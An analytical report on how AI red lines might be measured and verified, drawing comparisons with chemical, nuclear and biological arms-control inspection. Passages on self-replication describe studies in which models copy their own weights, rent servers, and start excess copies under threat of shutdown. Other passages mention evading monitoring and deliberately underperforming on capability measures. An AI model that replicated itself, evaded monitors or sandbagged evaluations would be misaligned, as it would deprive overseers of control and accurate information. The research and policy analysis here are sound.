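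Anthropic places its strongest models between its two thresholds. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but that it could not replace rare experts. The company held the latter conclusion "with some uncertainty", and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI first applied its lower threshold in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way. It did the same for GPT-5 a month later. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold.

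*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which Anthropic had expert teams work on demanding projects with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing a team's work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how novel its ideas were.

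These numbers support different conclusions, and Anthropic had not said in advance which of them it would use to decide. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of the higher threshold but asked what result would have counted as reaching it. He also doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. If a treaty did not specify the passing score, each government could choose one after seeing how its own companies' models had done.

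Mythos 5.2 also shows why it matters whether a limit covers a model or a product. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A limit on capability would treat both alike, but a limit on the help users receive could permit Fable and leave regulators to judge whether Anthropic vets Mythos customers well enough.

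### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people the model, withhold it from others and compare how they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial of this kind in a working laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

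Participants had up to 39 sessions over eight weeks. After a warm-up with a micropipette, a tool for measuring tiny volumes of liquid, they attempted three core tasks: growing mammalian cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together, these three tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. A separate task tested whether participants could measure RNA. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, and the investigators did not know who had used AI.

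Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three-quarters of the time.

Other results were more favourable to the models. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at the cell-growing task, against 55% of the internet group, though this difference was also just short of statistical significance. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps.

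The main result does not prove that the models gave no help, because only nine people finished in total. A rough calculation from those counts shows that the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about four-fifths in the success rate to nearly a tripling. The trial makes an enormous uplift in mid-2025 unlikely, but a government that had banned any "substantial" increase could not use it to determine whether the models were legal.

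### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose that a treaty defined a substantial increase as a doubling, and that 5% of novices succeed without AI. Testers would then need to tell a success rate of 10% from one of 5%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists and want an 80% chance, known as power, of finding a real one. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people needed in each group:

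n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 435

In the formula, 0.075 is the average of the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. The trial would need about 870 people, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. With a sample the size of theirs, the same formula gives only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a doubling from 5%. They could have reliably detected an effect only if AI had raised the success rate to around 20%.

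The rule should require the developer to show that any increase in the success rate is below the permitted margin. If it instead allowed a model whenever a trial found no significant difference, a developer would do best to run a small trial. If the true success rate were 5% in both groups, ruling out a five-point increase with the usual confidence would take about 300 people in each. That is still a large trial, but a developer whose trial was too small to rule out the increase would not be allowed to release the model.

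Testers could also choose an easier task. Detecting a doubling from 25% to 50% takes only about 58 people per group, because successes are more common and the gap is wider. But results on a task that a quarter of beginners can manage are weaker evidence of whether they could make a weapon.

Computer-based tests are cheaper still, and their results are quite different. In a study by Scale Labs, the biosecurity group SecureBio and university researchers, novices with AI consistently beat an internet-only group on biosecurity tasks and outdid trained experts on several benchmarks. The tasks involved no laboratory work, so they did not test the handling of cells and equipment, where most of Hong's participants failed. Some models would probably have crossed a threshold based on written tasks but not one based on laboratory work.

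Trials of this kind are also slow. Hong and colleagues ran theirs from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released stronger models. No trial of this design could test Anthropic's higher threshold, because that threshold concerns well-funded teams that lack one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, and nobody could recruit 435 such teams for each arm.

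### What counts as replication

Researchers have reached very different conclusions about whether models can replicate, even though replication looks easier to count because a copy is either running or not. They disagree mostly because they counted different things.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had already crossed the replication red line. They took two models with downloadable weights, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, connected them to software that let them run commands on a computer, and told them to replicate. A trial succeeded if the system produced a separate, live copy of itself without human help. Meta's model succeeded in half its trials and Alibaba's in 90%. In a 2025 follow-up, the team reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

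Critics objected that the experiment had removed nearly everything that makes replication difficult. The researchers asked the system to copy itself, it already had access to the weights, and it did not have to break into another machine or pay for one. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a model could escape from its developer and survive.

The wording of the Beijing line partly supports the Fudan team, since it mentions neither a second computer nor a security barrier. If a copy that involves neither counts as replication, the line prohibits many ordinary agents built on downloadable models. If it does not count, negotiators must specify which obstacles a system has to overcome, as the illustrative clause on replication tries to do.

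RepliBench, a test published in April 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and keeping the copy running. The test has 86 tasks in 20 families. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the families. It could rent cloud servers and get past simple security to copy weights. The models struggled to pass the identity checks that some providers require and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that they posed no credible threat of replicating on their own.

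AISI counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would therefore pass slightly more than half the time. This standard is sensible for a system that can try again unnoticed, but far too strict for one whose first failure would trigger an alarm.

Scores on separate tasks can overstate a model's ability to complete them in sequence. A model that succeeds 60% of the time at each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. A treaty would have to specify whether its threshold applied to each stage or to the whole chain.

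AISI reported in December 2025 that the best models' success rate on its simplified replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The models in all these studies are now at least a year old, so the results are best read as a minimum for what current systems can do.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) examined how AI agents behave when not asked to replicate. The researchers gave agents realistic jobs, such as sharing work among servers, in which starting copies was part of the task, and counted how often the agents started more than the job needed. Under pressure, for instance from a threat of shutdown, more than half of the 21 models exceeded the researchers' risk threshold. This test comes closer to the fear behind the red line, but an agent that starts too many servers may just be bad at estimating demand. The threshold also depends on a score the researchers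 devised, so a model that exceeded it could have stayed within the limit if they had weighted the parts of the score differently.

### Measuring self-improvement

Nobody can count self-improvement the way they can count running copies of a model, so developers have instead tried measuring the share of research that AI does and how fast models improve.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the estimate depends on the judgement of the systems it measures. The increase is probably more reliable than either figure alone, since a consistent bias in the ratings would affect both months.

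Even an accurate share would be a poor measure of speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their previous pace, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The share also doesn't show whether anyone has crossed the red line, because that depends on human approval and assistance. If people supervised throughout, Claude's share could reach 90% and Anthropic could still argue that it was in compliance.

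Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for speed. The company will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. In the policy's example, if more compute and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain each year, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain.

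METR examined how close Anthropic had come to the limit. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises what METR could publish. After eleven weeks of work and about 15 interviews, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

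The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when it included models from other companies. With the threshold at 2, that range includes both compliance and a clear breach.

Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares Anthropic's public account with its private one, which was less firm. In August the company said publicly that AI had accelerated its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report added that a true factor above 2 seemed plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz went further and objected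 to Anthropic's decision in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

A gap of 0.03 between the indicator and the limit matters mainly because the baseline can be disputed. The baseline is an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress, over at least three generations of models, that the company made before AI contributed much. A government that wanted more time could argue for a higher baseline, which would also raise the threshold.

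### Early-warning thresholds

With measurements this uncertain, waiting until a system reaches a red line is risky. The scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to provide much stronger assurance of safety.

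The gap between the warning threshold and the red line has to be wider than the measurement error plus whatever a model could gain before the next test. Google DeepMind leaves such a margin by running simpler tests with an alert threshold below the dangerous level. An alert leads to closer assessment. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in some weapons scenarios to set off the alert, but it did not conclude that the model had reached the dangerous level.

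Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" for automated research. For example, a warning set at 1.5 times normal progress would leave some room before the limit of 2. METR's main estimate would have triggered that warning, but the estimate that included other companies' models would not have, so even a warning needs an agreed method of calculation.

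A warning threshold also fails if passing it has no consequences for the developer. Companies have strong reasons to treat an alert as a prompt for more paperwork, and people soon ignore one that sounds at every release. The Venice proposal guards against this by shifting the burden of proof onto the developer once a model passes the threshold, but it leaves the actual levels for later work.

### Compute and chip limits

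The draft superintelligence treaty avoids most of these difficulties by limiting what goes into a model. Its drafters, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, count the arithmetic operations in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets two limits:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
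| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with official approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would have prohibited its training. The drafters acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They err on the side of caution because they think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. Companies and governments that see less danger would object that the treaty bans many useful models to stop a few dangerous ones.

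A second rule would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to reach 10²². The chip rule would therefore slow down anyone trying to break the upper limit in secret, but would do little to stop someone training above the lower limit without approval. Inspectors would still need a way to find the chips.

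The main weakness of any such number is that it becomes outdated, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in an example in Anthropic's policy, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. To address this, the draft treaty lets its members change the limits and restricts research that leads towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms. Restricting research is much less simple than counting operations, because someone must decide which research is dangerous.

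A limit on training compute meant for the most powerful AI systems may already miss some of them. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer, according to a December disclosure by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect. Some of the models below that figure advanced the state of the art. California's law on safety frameworks uses the same figure to define the most advanced models, though it also counts later rounds of training.

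### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI has suggested a measure between compute and capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare their models by how well they predict text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is an average penalty that grows as it gives lower probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. Perplexity expresses loss as a number of choices, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens.

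Pachocki gave figures for the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's own test text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 as the logarithm fell from 0.99 to 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies use such a measure to set shared limits. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman tied the first limit to whether people could still monitor what models do. As Constantin points out, they did not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company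 that ignored it.

The measure is better than compute at capturing algorithmic progress, because a developer that finds a more efficient algorithm gets a better score from the same number of operations. It also gives a continuous number, which avoids arguments about whether an agent really copied itself.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

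凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

OpenAI's own graph supports the objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Models learned to reason through hard problems in that period, mostly because of training whose effects perplexity does not capture. A government tracking only perplexity would have concluded that little had changed.

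Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but under a limit they would want a model to look worse at predicting text than it is. Kaplan argued that changes to training could worsen the loss figure at almost no cost and without weakening the finished model. Mowshowitz points out that comparing companies is already difficult because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Scoring per character on a shared, secret set of texts would solve much of that problem but would not stop deliberate underperformance.

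Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce systems that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training, and it says that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan wants companies to track three things besides loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

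Those measures also have problems, as the dispute over Anthropic's research threshold shows. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale measures AI ability in equal steps, so nobody can say whether a rise of ten points means the same at 130 as at 150. This is a strong objection to claims about how fast AI is improving, but a weaker one to a limit, which only has to rank more dangerous models above less dangerous ones. Loss did not rank GPT-4.5 and o3 correctly. A treaty could still use loss together with an index of finished models, and treat a model as over the limit if it passed either figure, so that a company could not evade the limit by moving its effort from one stage of training to the other.

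## How treaties check compliance

Whatever unit an AI limit used, someone would have to check that developers stayed within it. Weapons inspectors have done comparable work for decades, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives them the widest range of tools. Members declare what they have, inspectors visit to check the declarations, and laboratories analyse samples. A state that still doubts another member's compliance can ask that government to explain. As a last resort, it can request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a site it suspects.

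### Declaring and destroying chemical weapons

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it owns, where it keeps them and how much of each chemical there is. It must also report every year on factories that exceed the thresholds for scheduled chemicals.

Eight states declared chemical weapons stockpiles, and Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of the total. Inspectors compared each stockpile with its declaration and later stayed at the destruction plants to watch the work. The OPCW's annual report for 2023 records that the United States destroyed the last declared weapons that July, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. Since 1997 the OPCW has verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes, probably the best result any disarmament inspectorate has achieved.

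That precise figure covers only what governments declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but inspectors spent the next decade asking about gaps in its declaration, which the government kept amending. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In August 2025, according to OPCW (2026), chemical weapons experts from the old regime told the organisation about a location with undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. As with the Soviet biological programme, insiders provided information that years of official questions had failed to produce. The site was too dangerous to visit in 2025, so the OPCW advised the new authorities to leave the items where they were and protect them. Its inspectors went only after Syria sent the necessary security information in January 2026.

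### Routine inspections and samples

The American Chemical Society counted more than 5,500 OPCW inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. Inspectors had visited just over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, so after 17 years most had never been inspected. The society describes routine inspections as cooperative. Inspectors read production records, look at the equipment and check that the plant matches its declaration, without treating the owner as a suspect.

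Chemical companies worry that OPCW inspectors will learn their recipes, because the inspectors' portable instrument separates a sample into its ingredients and identifies each one. To address this, inspectors can set the software to report only chemicals relevant to the convention. They can then check a sample for sarin without seeing what else the company makes.

If a sample has to leave the site, the OPCW splits it and sends the parts to at least two laboratories that have passed its regular proficiency tests. It also sends control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical, so that the analysts do not know which sample is the real one. If the laboratories reach the same result, a government will find it harder to dismiss that result as a laboratory mistake.

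Routine verification continues even when members quarrel. Jakob, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that the OPCW continued this work in 2025, and that the improving situation in Syria made some of its meetings less confrontational.

### Asking for an explanation

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state with a concern about another member can question it directly, and that member has ten days to answer. The state that raised the concern can also ask the OPCW's Executive Council to obtain the explanation. If the doubt remains after 60 days, that state can request a special session of all the members.

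In October 2021, 45 members used the ten-day procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny. Russia met the deadline, but its reply consisted largely of questions for Western governments, and the 45 states learned little. The procedure works better for honest mistakes, such as a wrong tonnage in a factory's report, because the government wants to clear them up.

### The inspection nobody has requested

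A challenge inspection can take place at any site on a member's territory, declared or not. The member's government gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours.

Under the verification rules, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, the inspected state may reject the accuser's boundary around the site and propose another before inspectors enter. The two sides have up to 72 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to agree. Inspectors must get some access inside the original boundary within 108 hours (four and a half days), though their hosts may cover equipment, switch off computers and limit which rooms they enter. Meanwhile, the hosts must record every vehicle that leaves. A government could remove documents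 and small samples in that time, but dismantling a production line and cleaning away the traces would be much harder.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies on security agreements, notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not let a member refuse a challenge inspection. But a 1998 US law allows the president to turn inspectors away if a visit might threaten national security, and forbids them to send samples abroad for analysis. The United States has never had to use the law, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

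The OPCW's head told members in October 2025 that "the Secretariat cannot initiate any investigation" under the convention (OPCW, 2025). Its staff can only prepare for inspections. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) continues a series of readiness reports that members first asked for in 2003.

Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. An accuser has to name a place, which shows the suspect what the accuser's spies know. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the intelligence was out of date, the suspect can claim they have cleared it. The suspect can also request an inspection of the accuser's military sites in return. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection.

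Syria was a harder test. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of the Barzah research centre as a target. OPCW teams had visited the centre twice in 2017 and reported no banned activity. A challenge inspection could have tested the allies' claim that weapons work was going on there. It would have been slower than bombing, and it would have depended on a hostile government to keep the inspectors safe in a war.

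Some diplomats defend the procedure as a deterrent, since a government planning a secret plant has to consider that inspectors might arrive. The argument was more convincing in 1997 than it is now, because after 29 years without a request, a government that wants to cheat can reasonably expect that nobody will request an inspection.

### How much missing plutonium counts

The NPT sets no limit on how much plutonium a country without nuclear weapons may own, so a country can hold tonnes of it for peaceful use. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore check whether any material is missing, and the agency has to decide how much missing material they must be able to detect.

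The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a threshold called the significant quantity. It defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ...", as quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235.

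In June 2025, for example, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This stock contained 264 kg of uranium-235 (440 × 0.6), or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and in the following months inspectors could not reach the stock to check whether any was missing.

The significant quantity includes an allowance for material lost in manufacturing, so it is more than the minimum a bomb needs. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer could use much less. Lowering the figure would make inspections stricter and more expensive, and governments have left it unchanged.

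The agency also needs a deadline. An older edition of its glossary, held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines detection time as the maximum time that may pass between the diversion of nuclear material and its detection. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that this should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The agency assumes the state has already built the secret workshops and tested every other part of the weapon.

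| Material | Estimated time to make bomb components | Usual detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals for spent fuel and low-enriched uranium follow the rule, but the goal for metal does not. A well-prepared state could have its components ready about three weeks before the inspectors' deadline. Inspectors could remove that three-week gap by visiting every store of metal weekly, but this would cost far more, so the agency also uses cameras and tamper-proof seals between visits.

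Measurement error is also a problem at large plants. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium, may handle eight tonnes of plutonium a year, as Japan's plant at Rokkasho is meant to do. If measurements of the annual flow are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Someone could take enough plutonium for a bomb without the annual accounts showing anything unusual. Inspectors therefore have to balance the accounts more often, install their own instruments in the pipes and watch for tampering.

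The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT accept inspection under voluntary agreements. Inspectors drew conclusions only about "selected facilities" in these states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The countries with the most weapons material are therefore under the lightest international supervision.

### How many containers to check

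Inspectors also use the significant quantity to work out how large a sample they need. Suppose a store has 100 sealed containers, each with 1.6 kg of plutonium. A government that wants 8 kg has to empty five of them and refill them with something that looks and weighs the same. The inspectors cannot open all 100, but they want a 90% chance of finding at least one of the five.

If they choose 37 containers at random, 63 remain unchecked. The government escapes only if all five falsified containers are among the 63, and the chance of that is:

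63/100 × 62/99 × 61/98 × 60/97 × 59/96 ≈ 0.093

The inspectors therefore have a 90.7% chance of finding at least one. With 36 checks the chance would be 89.9%, so 37 is the smallest sample that meets the goal.

| Containers in store | Falsified | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 90 |
| 100 | 5 | 37 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 369 |
| 1,000 | 50 | about 44 |

Sampling saves inspectors a lot of work when cheating requires falsifying many items, but almost none when falsifying one is enough. If 5% of the containers are false, a store of 1,000 needs hardly more checks than a store of 100. But if a cheat needs to falsify only five containers, whatever the size of the store, inspectors have to check more than a third of the store.

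The calculation generously assumes that inspectors have a complete list of the containers, choose from it themselves, and recognise a false one whenever they open it. It also assumes that the owner cannot swap containers after learning which ones the inspectors have chosen. A thief could remove 80 g from every container instead of emptying five. Each container would then be only 5% short, and inspectors would need accurate measurements instead of a large sample. The IAEA plans for both methods by checking many items roughly and a few very precisely.

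### Monitoring a test ban that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has not yet taken effect, but its verification system has been running for years. In 1996 the signatories set up a commission in Vienna to build the system in advance, and they have paid for it ever since. More than 300 of the 337 planned facilities (321 stations and 16 laboratories) now meet the required standard.

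| Type of station | Number planned | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sounds from explosions in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |

North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006 was the first real trial of the network, which was then little more than half built. The explosion was smaller than a kiloton, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon that winds had carried some 7,000 km. The xenon was evidence that the explosion was nuclear, since a large amount of conventional explosives would also have shaken the ground.

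In 2009 North Korea set off a bigger explosion. About 60 stations located it, but none found any xenon, probably because the rock had sealed the gas in. Few experts doubted that the test was nuclear, but proving it would have required an on-site inspection, which the treaty allows only once it is in force. Even then, 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection.

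The system also depends on the goodwill of the countries that host the stations. In August 2019 an accident at a Russian naval test range killed several people and released radiation. Within days, four Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sharing the data was voluntary, which was hard to dispute because the treaty was not in force.

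Starting early has still been worthwhile. Scientists learned how the network performs on real explosions, and governments can no longer say, as the treaty's opponents in the US Senate did in 1999, that a test ban is impossible to monitor.

### Why nobody inspects for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no equivalent of the OPCW. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections, and the United States was willing to accept a treaty without them. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials saw little military use for them.

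Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been supposed to send each other annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Many governments send none, and nobody checks the ones that arrive. Giordano notes that participation and the quality of the reports vary.

After the Soviet programme came to light, members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a protocol to add verification. By early 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited some of the declared sites, chosen at random, and investigated suspected breaches at short notice.

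In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said redrafting could not save it. Wasil and colleagues attribute the decision to concerns about proprietary information, since American drug companies did not want foreign inspectors in their plants. American officials also argued that the visits would rarely catch a cheat, because a fermenter for vaccines looks much like one for weapons. The inspections could be both too intrusive and too weak, because visits limited enough to protect a company's secrets may be too limited to expose a weapons programme. The talks stopped, and the protocol has stayed a draft.

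Iraq in the 1990s is the best evidence that biological inspections can work. UN inspectors discovered from suppliers' records that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it, and its hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that. Faced with these figures, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had run an offensive programme and produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. It admitted filling bombs and missile warheads only in August, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. But the inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country and that no government would grant voluntarily.

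Members reopened the question in December 2022 by creating a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification as one of its seven subjects. The October 2025 version of its report, BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), recommends setting up another working group to develop a verification system, and does not include one itself. The new group would study mandatory declarations, on-site checks and ways to investigate alleged breaches, and would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032.

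Members have struggled to agree on even this modest step. According to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), there was a clear consensus in February 2026 that the new group should exist, but not on what it should cover. The United States wanted to limit verification to the duties not to make biological weapons and to destroy existing ones. Others wanted it to cover more of the treaty, in some cases including the promise to share biological technology for peaceful uses. Members also argued over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", although they had accepted the same words in 2022.

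CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that negotiators had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, by the end of the August session. But the group decides by consensus, so any one government can block the report, and agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the report as a whole fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

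After August, the working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention had only five working days left. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists its last session as 7 to 11 December 2026. If that session succeeds and everything afterwards goes to plan, members will receive proposals for verification 31 years after the protocol collapsed, and will then have to decide whether to adopt them.

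CBW Events also makes a case for the convention as it stands. Biological weapons have not spread the way many people feared half a century ago, and this is partly because of the ban, which may well have made such weapons disreputable. But without inspectors, nobody can be sure how many governments have obeyed it.

### Fewer new agreements with inspectors

The biological talks are not the only ones to have stalled. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they provide. Nearly 40% provide none. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

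The figure of zero for the 2000s depends on what counts as a new verified agreement. In 2006 five Central Asian states signed a treaty that makes their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone and requires each of them to accept IAEA inspections. Many other countries gave the agency wider access that decade by adding a protocol to their existing agreements with it. The decline is clearest among the major powers, which stopped agreeing to new inspections of each other's weapons and then let the old ones lapse.

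Wan and colleagues think that verification needs "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", but the vulnerability is clearer in the historical record than the trust. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors under the INF Treaty of 1987 after four decades of hostility, and governments that trusted each other would have needed them less. Each wanted to know what the other was doing and was willing to be inspected in return.

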